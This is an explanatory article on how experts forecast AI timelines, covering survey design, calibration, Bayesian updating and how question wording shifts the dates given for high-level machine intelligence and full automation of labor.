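# Overconfidence and resistance to updating in expert forecasts of AI timelines

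## What a timeline forecast says and what good updating would look like

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability, such as doing every task that human workers do. Survey researchers, journalists and governments regularly ask experts for these forecasts, which inform decisions about research funding, regulation and security planning. Some company executives name a year before 2030, while the median answer to one standard survey question is still near the end of the century. Most groups that give timelines have moved them earlier since 2020, in some cases by decades.

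Psychologists who study judgment have found that people forecasting other subjects tend to be more confident than their record justifies and can be slow to revise their opinions. It is hard to establish whether AI experts share these faults, because nobody can judge an expert's reasoning from the forecast date alone. An expert may have good reasons for keeping a date or bad reasons for changing it.

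### A date is one point on a curve

A forecaster who answers "2045" could mean the year by which arrival becomes more likely than not, the single most likely year, or the year by which they would be nearly certain of arrival. Careful surveys therefore ask for probabilities as well as years. An answer of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090 describes a distribution, which spreads probability over the years in which the event might happen. Newspapers usually print the median, the year at 50%. Two people can share a median of 2045 and still disagree about most of what matters for planning, since one may see a 20% chance of arrival within three years and the other almost none.

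The longest-running survey of AI researchers, which the research project AI Impacts has repeated since 2016, collects answers in this form. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2023 round by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, then averaging the curves. The averaged curve for the survey's main milestone reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski found that a more flexible type of curve hardly changes the result. Taking the median across respondents instead of the mean changes it a great deal, but he has very low confidence that this would be an improvement.

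An averaged curve also combines each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which presents a monthly survey of a standing panel, the two sources each accounted for about half of the spread. A group curve can therefore be wide even if every expert in the group is overconfident.

The milestone behind the 2047 figure is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the AI Impacts survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions tell respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service,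 and to think about feasibility and leave adoption aside. (A review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment too, but the survey's wording excludes that.)

Researchers give very different dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), although the two milestones appear to be nearly the same event. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report on that survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the 50% year as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, so the wording of a question can evidently shift an expert's date by decades.

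Other questions allow for the possibility that the milestone never arrives. In April and May 2026 the longitudinal panel answered one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The question defined it as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

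A headline could fairly say that experts expect AGI in 2050, and it would mislead. Multiplying through by the 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median in the later 2050s. (The sum is rough, because each input is itself a median across panelists.)

### Who gives the forecasts

AI researchers who publish at the main conferences know the technology, but few have any training in forecasting. They are a broader group than the people building the most advanced systems. The AI Impacts survey draws its names from these conferences, so it probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish there less and less.

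Company leaders and staff have the best view of the next generation of models, but they also have money and reputation at stake, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to take such jobs. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes these points in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which compares groups of forecasters. For *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the US public, and staff expected much faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Better information, self-selection, and financial or reputational interest would each produce a gap like this, so the gap alone isn't evidence for one explanation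 over the others.

Economists usually forecast AI's effects on growth and employment instead. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also asked 69 economists to divide their probability among scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030.

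Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers pick for their record of accurate forecasts. Those in the institute's studies had either finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in at least one year or done very well on a public forecasting site. Crowd platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. The Metaculus crowd has a good record on near-term events, but 80,000 Hours suspects that the platform's AGI question attracts people unusually interested in AI.

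| Who | When | Forecast | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% chance by 2042 | Portfolio |
| Anthropic staff | Published October 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% of staff expect it by 2030 (US adults: 39%) | Sacher and colleagues |
| Economists | October 2025 to February 2026 | "Rapid" scenario, with AI running businesses as well as a competent chief executive | 14% chance for 2030, on average | Forecasting Research Institute |
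| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI as the longitudinal panel defines it | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus crowd | February 2026 | AGI on a definition that includes robotics | 25% chance by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |

Each row is based on a different question, and the numbers are not all of the same kind. The 91% is a share of people and doesn't measure how sure any of them is, while the 14% is an average of probabilities.

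### Calibration and overconfidence

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance occur. A forecaster is overconfident if they state more certainty than their accuracy warrants, by giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100% or ranges that are too narrow.

The economists in the institute's study gave ranges of this kind, called 80% credible intervals, which they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Their interval for annual US growth in 2050, in the rapid scenario, ran from 1% to 7%. Testing for overconfidence requires many such intervals. If the true value fell inside only half of them, the economists would be overconfident, even if each interval, like this one, had looked sensible. A single miss would prove nothing, because a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals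 miss one time in five.

Forecasters may also be overconfident in either direction, whether they give AGI a 2% or a 98% chance of arriving by 2040.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is following either a fast trend, with 20% probability, or a slow one, with 80%. A new model then achieves a result that was three times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow. The odds on the fast trend were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies them by three, the likelihood ratio, so the new odds are 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

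The timeline forecast changes too. Suppose the forecaster gives HLMI by 2040 an 80% chance if the fast trend holds and a 10% chance if the slow one does. The result then raises the overall chance from 24% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) to 40%.

Under-reaction means changing a forecast by less than the evidence warrants, as this forecaster would by going from 20% to 25%. Over-reaction means changing it by more, say to 80%. Both changes are in the right direction, so direction alone doesn't show whether someone updated well. Over-reaction often comes from counting the same evidence twice. A second, independent result of the same strength would justify moving from 43% to 69%, but if three companies report similar scores because they all adopted the same technique, their scores are closer to one result than to three.

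The absence of an expected result is also evidence. If the result had a 60% chance on the fast trend and a 20% chance on the slow one, its absence is twice as likely on the slow trend, and the forecaster should drop from 20% to about 11%. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster has a 28% chance of rising to 43% and a 72% chance of falling to 11%, which averages to 20%. Good forecasters therefore expect their next revision to be zero on average, and statisticians test published revisions for this property.

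The weak point in practice is the likelihood ratio of three, which forecasters have to estimate for themselves. A forecaster who thinks benchmarks (standardised tests of AI models) are a poor guide to real work will consider a high score about as likely on either trend. The ratio is then close to one, and the 20% hardly changes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes disagreement about how well benchmarks reflect real work as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. This disagreement may not be typical, though. Among the forecasters Epoch AI studied, those who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to expect higher benchmark scores. Many of those with later dates therefore expected slower progress on the tests.

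### When nothing happens

The passing of time is evidence too, and its effect on a timeline is easy to misread. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if AGI has not arrived by the start of a given year, it has a 5% chance of arriving during that year. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 13.5 years. At the start of 2016, the forecaster's median is therefore the middle of 2029. If AGI has not arrived ten years later and the forecaster still puts the yearly chance at 5%, the median is the middle of 2039. It has moved back ten years, though the forecaster has made no error and has not changed their mind.

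This bears on the old complaint that AGI is always twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues call the pattern "moving horizon" bias and cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they made the forecast. The dataset was small, as the RAND review acknowledges. Even if the finding is correct, forecasters who always gave AGI the same yearly chance of arriving, between 2.7% and 4.5%, would produce that pattern. To show bias, a critic would have to show that forecasters had reason to change the yearly chance and did not.

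A constant chance is a special assumption that suits a field waiting for one unpredictable insight better than a field that advances by accumulation. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should let the date slip even faster. For example, someone who gives equal odds to a 10% and a 1% yearly chance of AGI has a median about 17 years away. After ten years without AGI, the probability of the 10% rate falls from 50% to 28%, and the median is then about 38 years away.

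Visible progress towards the goal moves the date earlier again, so a forecaster who gives the same date for several years has in effect revised the forecast. If the forecaster with the 5% yearly chance gives mid-2039 as the date at the start of 2026 and again at the start of 2030, the implied yearly chance has risen to 7%.

### What an unchanged date can mean

Suppose that in 2023 an expert gave 2050 as their median forecast for AGI, and in 2026 they give 2050 again. The expert could have arrived at the same year in quite different ways.

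- The expert never looked at the news. A stale forecast leaves out relevant evidence that was available when the expert gave it.
- The expert looked, and under-reacted. The evidence warranted 2040, and the expert shaded the odds a little without touching the date.
- The expert over-reacted, twice. A run of strong results brought the date forward to 2042, and then one disappointing product launch sent it all the way back.
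- The expert engaged in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Or 2050 is an identity-protective estimate, one that the expert keeps because changing it would cost standing in a group or a public reputation.
- The expert reasoned well. Progress since 2023 was about what they had expected, or they had good grounds for thinking the impressive results uninformative.

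Overconfidence can occur with any of these, because it means the range around 2050 is too narrow. The expert's view can also change while the median stays the same. For example, the 10% year might have moved from 2035 to 2029 without any change in the 50% year.

A forecast is stale if it ignores evidence that was available when it was made, whatever its age. On 8 May 2026, three days before the panel's spring survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. This means that the model completed software tasks that take skilled humans that long four times out of five. The best figure when the survey opened had been 1.5 hours. A panelist who answered in April could not have known about the new result, but an answer on 10 May that ignored it would have been stale. The AI Impacts answers were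 given in December 2024 and published in September 2026, and that delay does not make them stale.

A changed forecast is no easier to interpret than an unchanged one. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was naming 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He attributed part of his confidence to progress with AI agents. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. Choosing language to persuade others is different from motivated reasoning, in which people mislead themselves. Outsiders can check more when forecasters publish an itemised list of reasons with each revision, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) did in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

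### Scoring a forecast, and why the long-range ones have no score

Once the outcome is known, calculation can replace some of this guesswork. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three of ten questions turn out "yes". Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gave 30% to every question scores 0.49 on those three and 0.09 on the other seven, an average of 0.21. One who gave 10% to every question averages 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time, because 10% was too certain. The 30% forecaster was perfectly calibrated but still did much worse than someone who gave 90% to the three that happened and 10% to the seven that did not, who would average 0.01. The score also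 discourages forecasters from overstating their certainty, since a person who believes 30% can expect 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 10%.

The formula cannot yet be applied to long-range AGI timelines. AGI has not happened, so, as Sarma and colleagues put it, there are no resolved forecasts. Its arrival would also be a one-time event, and measuring calibration requires many outcomes. The early part of a forecast curve can be scored sooner, but those scores do little to separate forecasters. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If that year ends without it, they will score 0.01 and a sceptic who said 1% will score 0.0001, a difference far too small to rank them.

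Shorter-range forecasts can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. It is uncertain what this ranking implies for forecasts about the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. There is no track record yet for judging whether superforecasters' skill at forecasting should count for more than AI researchers' knowledge of AI.

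## Four views of why expert timelines move or stay put

People who make or study AI timelines give roughly four explanations for why experts' dates move or stay put. Some think experts react too slowly to progress, and others think the evidence doesn't yet justify confidence in near dates. A third group thinks well-informed people can reasonably continue to disagree, and a fourth thinks the dates experts give in surveys are too loosely held to count as beliefs. These groups overlap; the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, make arguments that support the last three views.

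### Experts react too slowly

When a trend speeds up, a forecaster has to guess whether the new pace will last. In early 2025, after AI progress had accelerated, Todd set many of his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and a return to the older one. The faster trend continued, and those forecasts turned out too low.

A forecaster who updates only halfway toward a faster exponential trend can still miss by a wide margin. In early 2025 METR found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months most recently. Over 21 months, the slower rate gives three doublings, or 8-fold growth, and the faster rate gives six, or 64-fold growth. A forecaster who settles on four and a half doublings expects about 23-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of almost three if the faster rate holds.

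Todd also admits to a mistake about scale. On a trend that grows by a constant factor, a benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% has made the same size of jump as one that rises from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who think in percentage points see a gain of two, and expect the next step to go from 10% to 12%. (The rule has to break down as scores approach 100%.)

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, finds the same habit outside AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he recalls that United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and that energy forecasters kept expecting solar installation to stall, but both trends continued. Alexander accepts that every exponential trend flattens eventually. He objects when forecasters predict that a trend will flatten now without a reason based on what drives it. In an epidemic,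 such a reason might be that few people remain to infect.

A careful model can also produce a late date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report estimated how much computation AGI would need and projected that supply would reach that level in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges the report's premises sound but its date about twenty years too late. Such dates depend heavily on the growth rate. If AGI needed a trillion times more effective computation than today, supply would reach that level in 30 years if it grew tenfold every 30 months, but in 15 years if it grew tenfold every 15 months. The article's judgment is provisional, though, because it compares Cotra's date with other people's current forecasts.

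In November 2026, many forecasters shortened their AI timelines after a new METR report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought many of these changes should have come months earlier, and described them as "people fixing their failure to update previously". He also worried that some forecasters were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible.

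Many forecasts can be too low for the same reason. If AI progress as a whole speeds up, forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low. A forecaster who gave even odds to the two trends in early 2025 may have read the evidence correctly and been unlucky. Alexander once judged the experts more favorably. He reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey for Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and concluded that, in the broadest summary, the experts had got the pace of progress "just right".

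If experts react too slowly to evidence, their revisions should keep going in the same direction. They should move their dates earlier in one survey and earlier again in the next, partly because of news they already had during the first. AI progress should also outpace most forecasts in several separate periods, including some without a sudden acceleration in the trend.

### Confident near dates outrun the evidence

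For decades, people have been announcing that thinking machines would arrive soon. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, writes that many people infer from the field's repeated over-hyping that today's dates are probably too early as well. The political scientist Yascha Mounk gives an example in his interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026). In 2017, someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed out of a window at a green field and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months.

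Other people's failed predictions are a guide to today's predictions only if both rest on similar evidence, and sceptics have also been badly wrong. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would solve major open problems in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

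Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on AI failing at such things. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates progress in methods from progress in applications, and benchmarks measure only methods. GPT-4, for example, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which US lawyers take to qualify. But the exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which suits a language model, and too little to practical skills that are harder to test, so the score shows little about how well GPT-4 could practise law.

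Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the route from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers first develop the capability, such as language models that write code. Companies then build products around it, such as AI code editors. Early adopters use the products for modest purposes such as making simple apps. People and organisations adapt how they live and work only later.

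Each stage can only move so fast, and better models don't remove all of the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. Narayanan told Mounk that he expects AI to take "decades, not months or years" to transform the economy.

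"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. Neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's opinion of the thesis, even if it changes other people's forecasts. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. Because their thesis allows for both kinds of news, the fact that they haven't changed their views doesn't show that they are under-reacting.

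A position that capability news cannot shift needs some other test, and they offer a few. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also plan to use their leaderboard for AI agents to warn when agents become capable enough to transform real work, a development that would challenge their claims about slow adoption much more strongly. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale".

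*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow spread of advanced AI and the strict speed limits. Much of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if this happened, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but the exception for a discontinuity looks like a concession.

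The normal technology argument is about when AI will have its effects, whereas the HLMI question is about when the technology will be feasible. Someone could accept an early date for HLMI and still expect decades of slow adoption. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), comes closer to disputing capability dates. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, so they favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones in everyday work. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's charts suggest. If so, the benchmark trend could continue as forecast and AGI could still be further away than the charts imply.

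Other critics object to the precision of the near dates. A computational physicist known online as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined how the scenario's modellers had dated the "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. They gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a series:

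4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, even if it starts at a nanosecond. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure, although the result depends heavily on it. At 5%, it would take 90 months.

titotal also fitted two simple curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other only a few months. The critique concludes that even the broad ranges in *AI 2027* are "still severe underestimates of the uncertainty involved".

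This argument supports wider distributions but doesn't by itself favour later dates. Most of the six curves that titotal drew to illustrate the uncertainty predict superhuman coders within about ten years, and some within just over one. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the corrections but still regarded superhuman coders by 2027 as "a serious possibility".

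If forecasts of near dates go beyond the evidence, most of those dates should pass without the predicted event, and the forecasters should have to move them later. Forecasts of AI's practical effects should also prove too high, even where forecasts of test scores prove too low. An older analysis of Metaculus forecasts by a researcher at Open Philanthropy found roughly this pattern. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated other indicators, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Todd and Naam could then both be right, about different quantities. However, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, which fits poorly with the sceptics' view.

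### Informed people can reasonably go on disagreeing

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Under Bayes' rule, this disagreement need not be a sign of stubbornness, because people who start with different beliefs can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

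The forecaster in the earlier example gave the fast trend a 20% probability and moved to 43% after a result that was three times as likely under that trend as otherwise. A colleague who started at 2% should move only to about 6%. Both updates are correct, but the gap between the two forecasters grows from 18 to 37 percentage points. The colleague would need four independent results of that strength to go above 50%. The starting points themselves may come from judgements that no recent benchmark can settle, such as how closely AI resembles earlier technologies.

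Most near-term evidence also does little to show which long-term outcome is coming. titotal's two curves nearly coincide where there are data, so the data favour almost neither, even though the curves diverge later. In Epoch AI's study of forecasts for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The same study quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming "more impressive" at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but "more useful" at the rate that people with long timelines predict. Both groups can therefore point to results from the past year that matched their expectations.

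Narayanan and Kapoor think the divide goes deeper than starting probabilities. In their account, the assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence within a worldview support one another. They say that when the *AI 2027* side asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will look much like 2025. The questioners then press them for a scenario of 2035 or 2045, and treat the lack of one as a defect. The two sides also disagree about their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds. Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander, but Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their original essay because they think the bottlenecks are elsewhere.

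Different priors can explain why two people continue to disagree, but they don't justify either person's failure to update. An expert who gave the fast trend a 2% probability in 2020, has since seen several results that favour it, and still gives it 2% has not applied Bayes' rule.

If two groups disagree reasonably, the same news should therefore move their timelines in the same direction, each by an amount that suits its starting point, while the gap between them remains. People in each group should be able to say in advance what would change their minds. Debate might help them find the questions their disagreement depends on without bringing their timelines much closer together.

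### Survey dates are too soft to count as beliefs

All three accounts assume that an expert has a timeline to revise. Many AI researchers work on narrow technical problems and may never have considered when machines will do every job until a survey asks them. They may then improvise an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Even people who follow the subject closely can answer in a hurry. Todd, for example, describes his answers to the longitudinal panel as "formal (if rushed)".

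According to Sarma and colleagues, the framing of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The AI Impacts survey's median date for HLMI moved by about as much, 13 years, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. On this view, that shift may not mean that experts changed their minds.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects, and that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. They also doubt that people would necessarily know, even afterwards, whether someone had built AGI. It is hard to be confident about the date of an event that one might not recognise. They made a related complaint about estimates of extinction risk in a 2024 essay, which AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* lists with the subtitle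 "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

Answers that depend on a question's wording can still contain information. If the wording adds ten years to everyone's date in two successive surveys, the ten years cancel out when researchers compare the surveys. Sarma and colleagues trust the general movement towards earlier dates, which also appears in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, much more than any particular year. Random error largely averages out over a thousand respondents, but in one person it can easily hide a change of mind or look like one.

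If survey dates really are this unreliable, the same person should give inconsistent answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing. People who answer twice within a few weeks, with no important news in between, should often name quite different years, and the second year should be later than the first about as often as it is earlier.

### Where the views part

Some observations, such as an unchanged median, fit several of these views at once. Six questions do more to separate them.

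- Do the dates depend on the wording of the question? If small changes in wording move experts by decades, a difference between two surveys says little about their beliefs unless both asked exactly the same thing.
- Do the same people change their answers? A survey's median can move because different people replied. Following individuals would show whether they drift steadily in one direction, as slow reaction implies, or jump about at random, as soft answers would.
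- Were the forecasts that researchers can now score too narrow? Slow reaction and premature confidence can both leave the outcome outside a forecaster's range. Progress would tend to come in above the range in the first case and below it in the second.
- Are revisions excessive? Repeated moves in the same direction suggest that forecasters are catching up with old evidence, while moves that they soon reverse suggest that they gave too much weight to the latest news.
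- Does argument move anyone? If people disagree because they lack each other's information, discussion should bring them together. If they start from different priors, they may understand each other perfectly and stay where they are. So would people who are merely stubborn, which makes it important to see how both sides respond when one of their cruxes is settled.
- Do the errors follow interests? None of the four views requires bias, and any of them could provide cover for it. Company staff might give dates that are too early, and well-known sceptics dates that are too late, because each has something to lose by moving. To show this, a critic would need errors that line up with money, reputation or group loyalty among people who had the same information.

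## How question wording changes the date experts give

In October 2023, the AI Impacts survey collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but the same chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) only by 2116. The 69-year gap between two descriptions of nearly the same event supports the view that survey dates are not firm enough to count as beliefs, though how strongly depends on what causes the gap.

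### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues found in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that experts gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every occupation, than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The gap was still 56 years in the December 2024 round that Portfolio describes. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap but don't know the cause.

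Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A respondent who fears a world war might therefore give FAOL a later date. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The pooled HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047, when the FAOL curve is still below 20%. If the curves describe the same event and differ only because of this assumption, respondents must see at least a 60% chance of a disruption that stops AI research before mid-century (a 40% chance of avoiding one, times 50%, gives 20%). It is very unlikely that most AI researchers believe this.

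The FAOL question also comes at the end of a sequence. Respondents first say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may lead them to give a later date for all occupations together. If so, the later date could be the more carefully considered of the two.

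Some respondents may have misread the questions. They could have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks, or taken FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, although the wording excludes this. The occupations respondents named as the last to be automated give little evidence that they were thinking of physical work, since the largest group was in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

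### Giving a year or giving a probability

Wording also matters when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues assigned respondents at random to one of two formats. Half of them saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half saw periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the probability of HLMI within each. (For FAOL the longest period was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, which the researchers kept for consistency.)

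In both formats, respondents give points on the same curve. A respondent who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" in the first format and "50%" in the second. The median answers listed in Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts aren't consistent across the two formats.

| Format | Question | Median answer, HLMI | Median answer, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
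| Give a year | Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Give a year | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Give a year | Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Give a probability | Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Give a probability | Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Give a probability | Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 40 years away. After curve fitting and pooling, the figures are 17 and 34 years, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally to get the published date of 2047, because they don't know which format is more accurate.

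Each respondent saw only one format, so no one gave contradictory answers. But random assignment made the two groups alike in everything except the format, so many respondents would have given a quite different date if they had seen the other one. People whose answers can double because of the format don't have a firm belief about the year.

Experts may still have a rough timeline in mind. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, which would be odd if people were making up dates with no opinion behind them. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* responding to critics that it takes about 15 minutes, which leaves little time to work out a timeline from scratch. However, 1,113 respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 621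 had thought about them little or very little. Many of those 1,113 had presumably thought about dates too. Grace advises treating the forecasts as "rough estimates".

### From three answers to one curve

Grace and colleagues turn the respondents' answers into a single date in four steps.

1. They clean the data. If someone wrote "2033" where the question wanted a number of years, they change it to 10. They record "never" as 100 million years, and they remove answers in which the probability of HLMI falls as time passes. (In 2023, 196 people gave answers of that kind.)
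2. They fit a gamma curve, *F*(*t*), to each person's three points. The curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. Software chooses the pair that makes the sum of (*p* − *F*(*t*))² over the three points as small as possible, where *p* is the probability that the person gave for year *t*.
3. They average the curves year by year. The pooled chance of HLMI by 2040 is the mean of everyone's fitted chance for 2040.
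4. They read off the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%.

Averaging the years directly would not work because a few people answered "never", which raises the mean for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

The second step distorts some people's answers, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. The formula allows this because it treats an error of a few percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale, even near 100%, where such an error turns real doubt into near certainty. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. More flexible curves hardly change the pooled result, though, so the fitting isn't why the headline dates are fragile.

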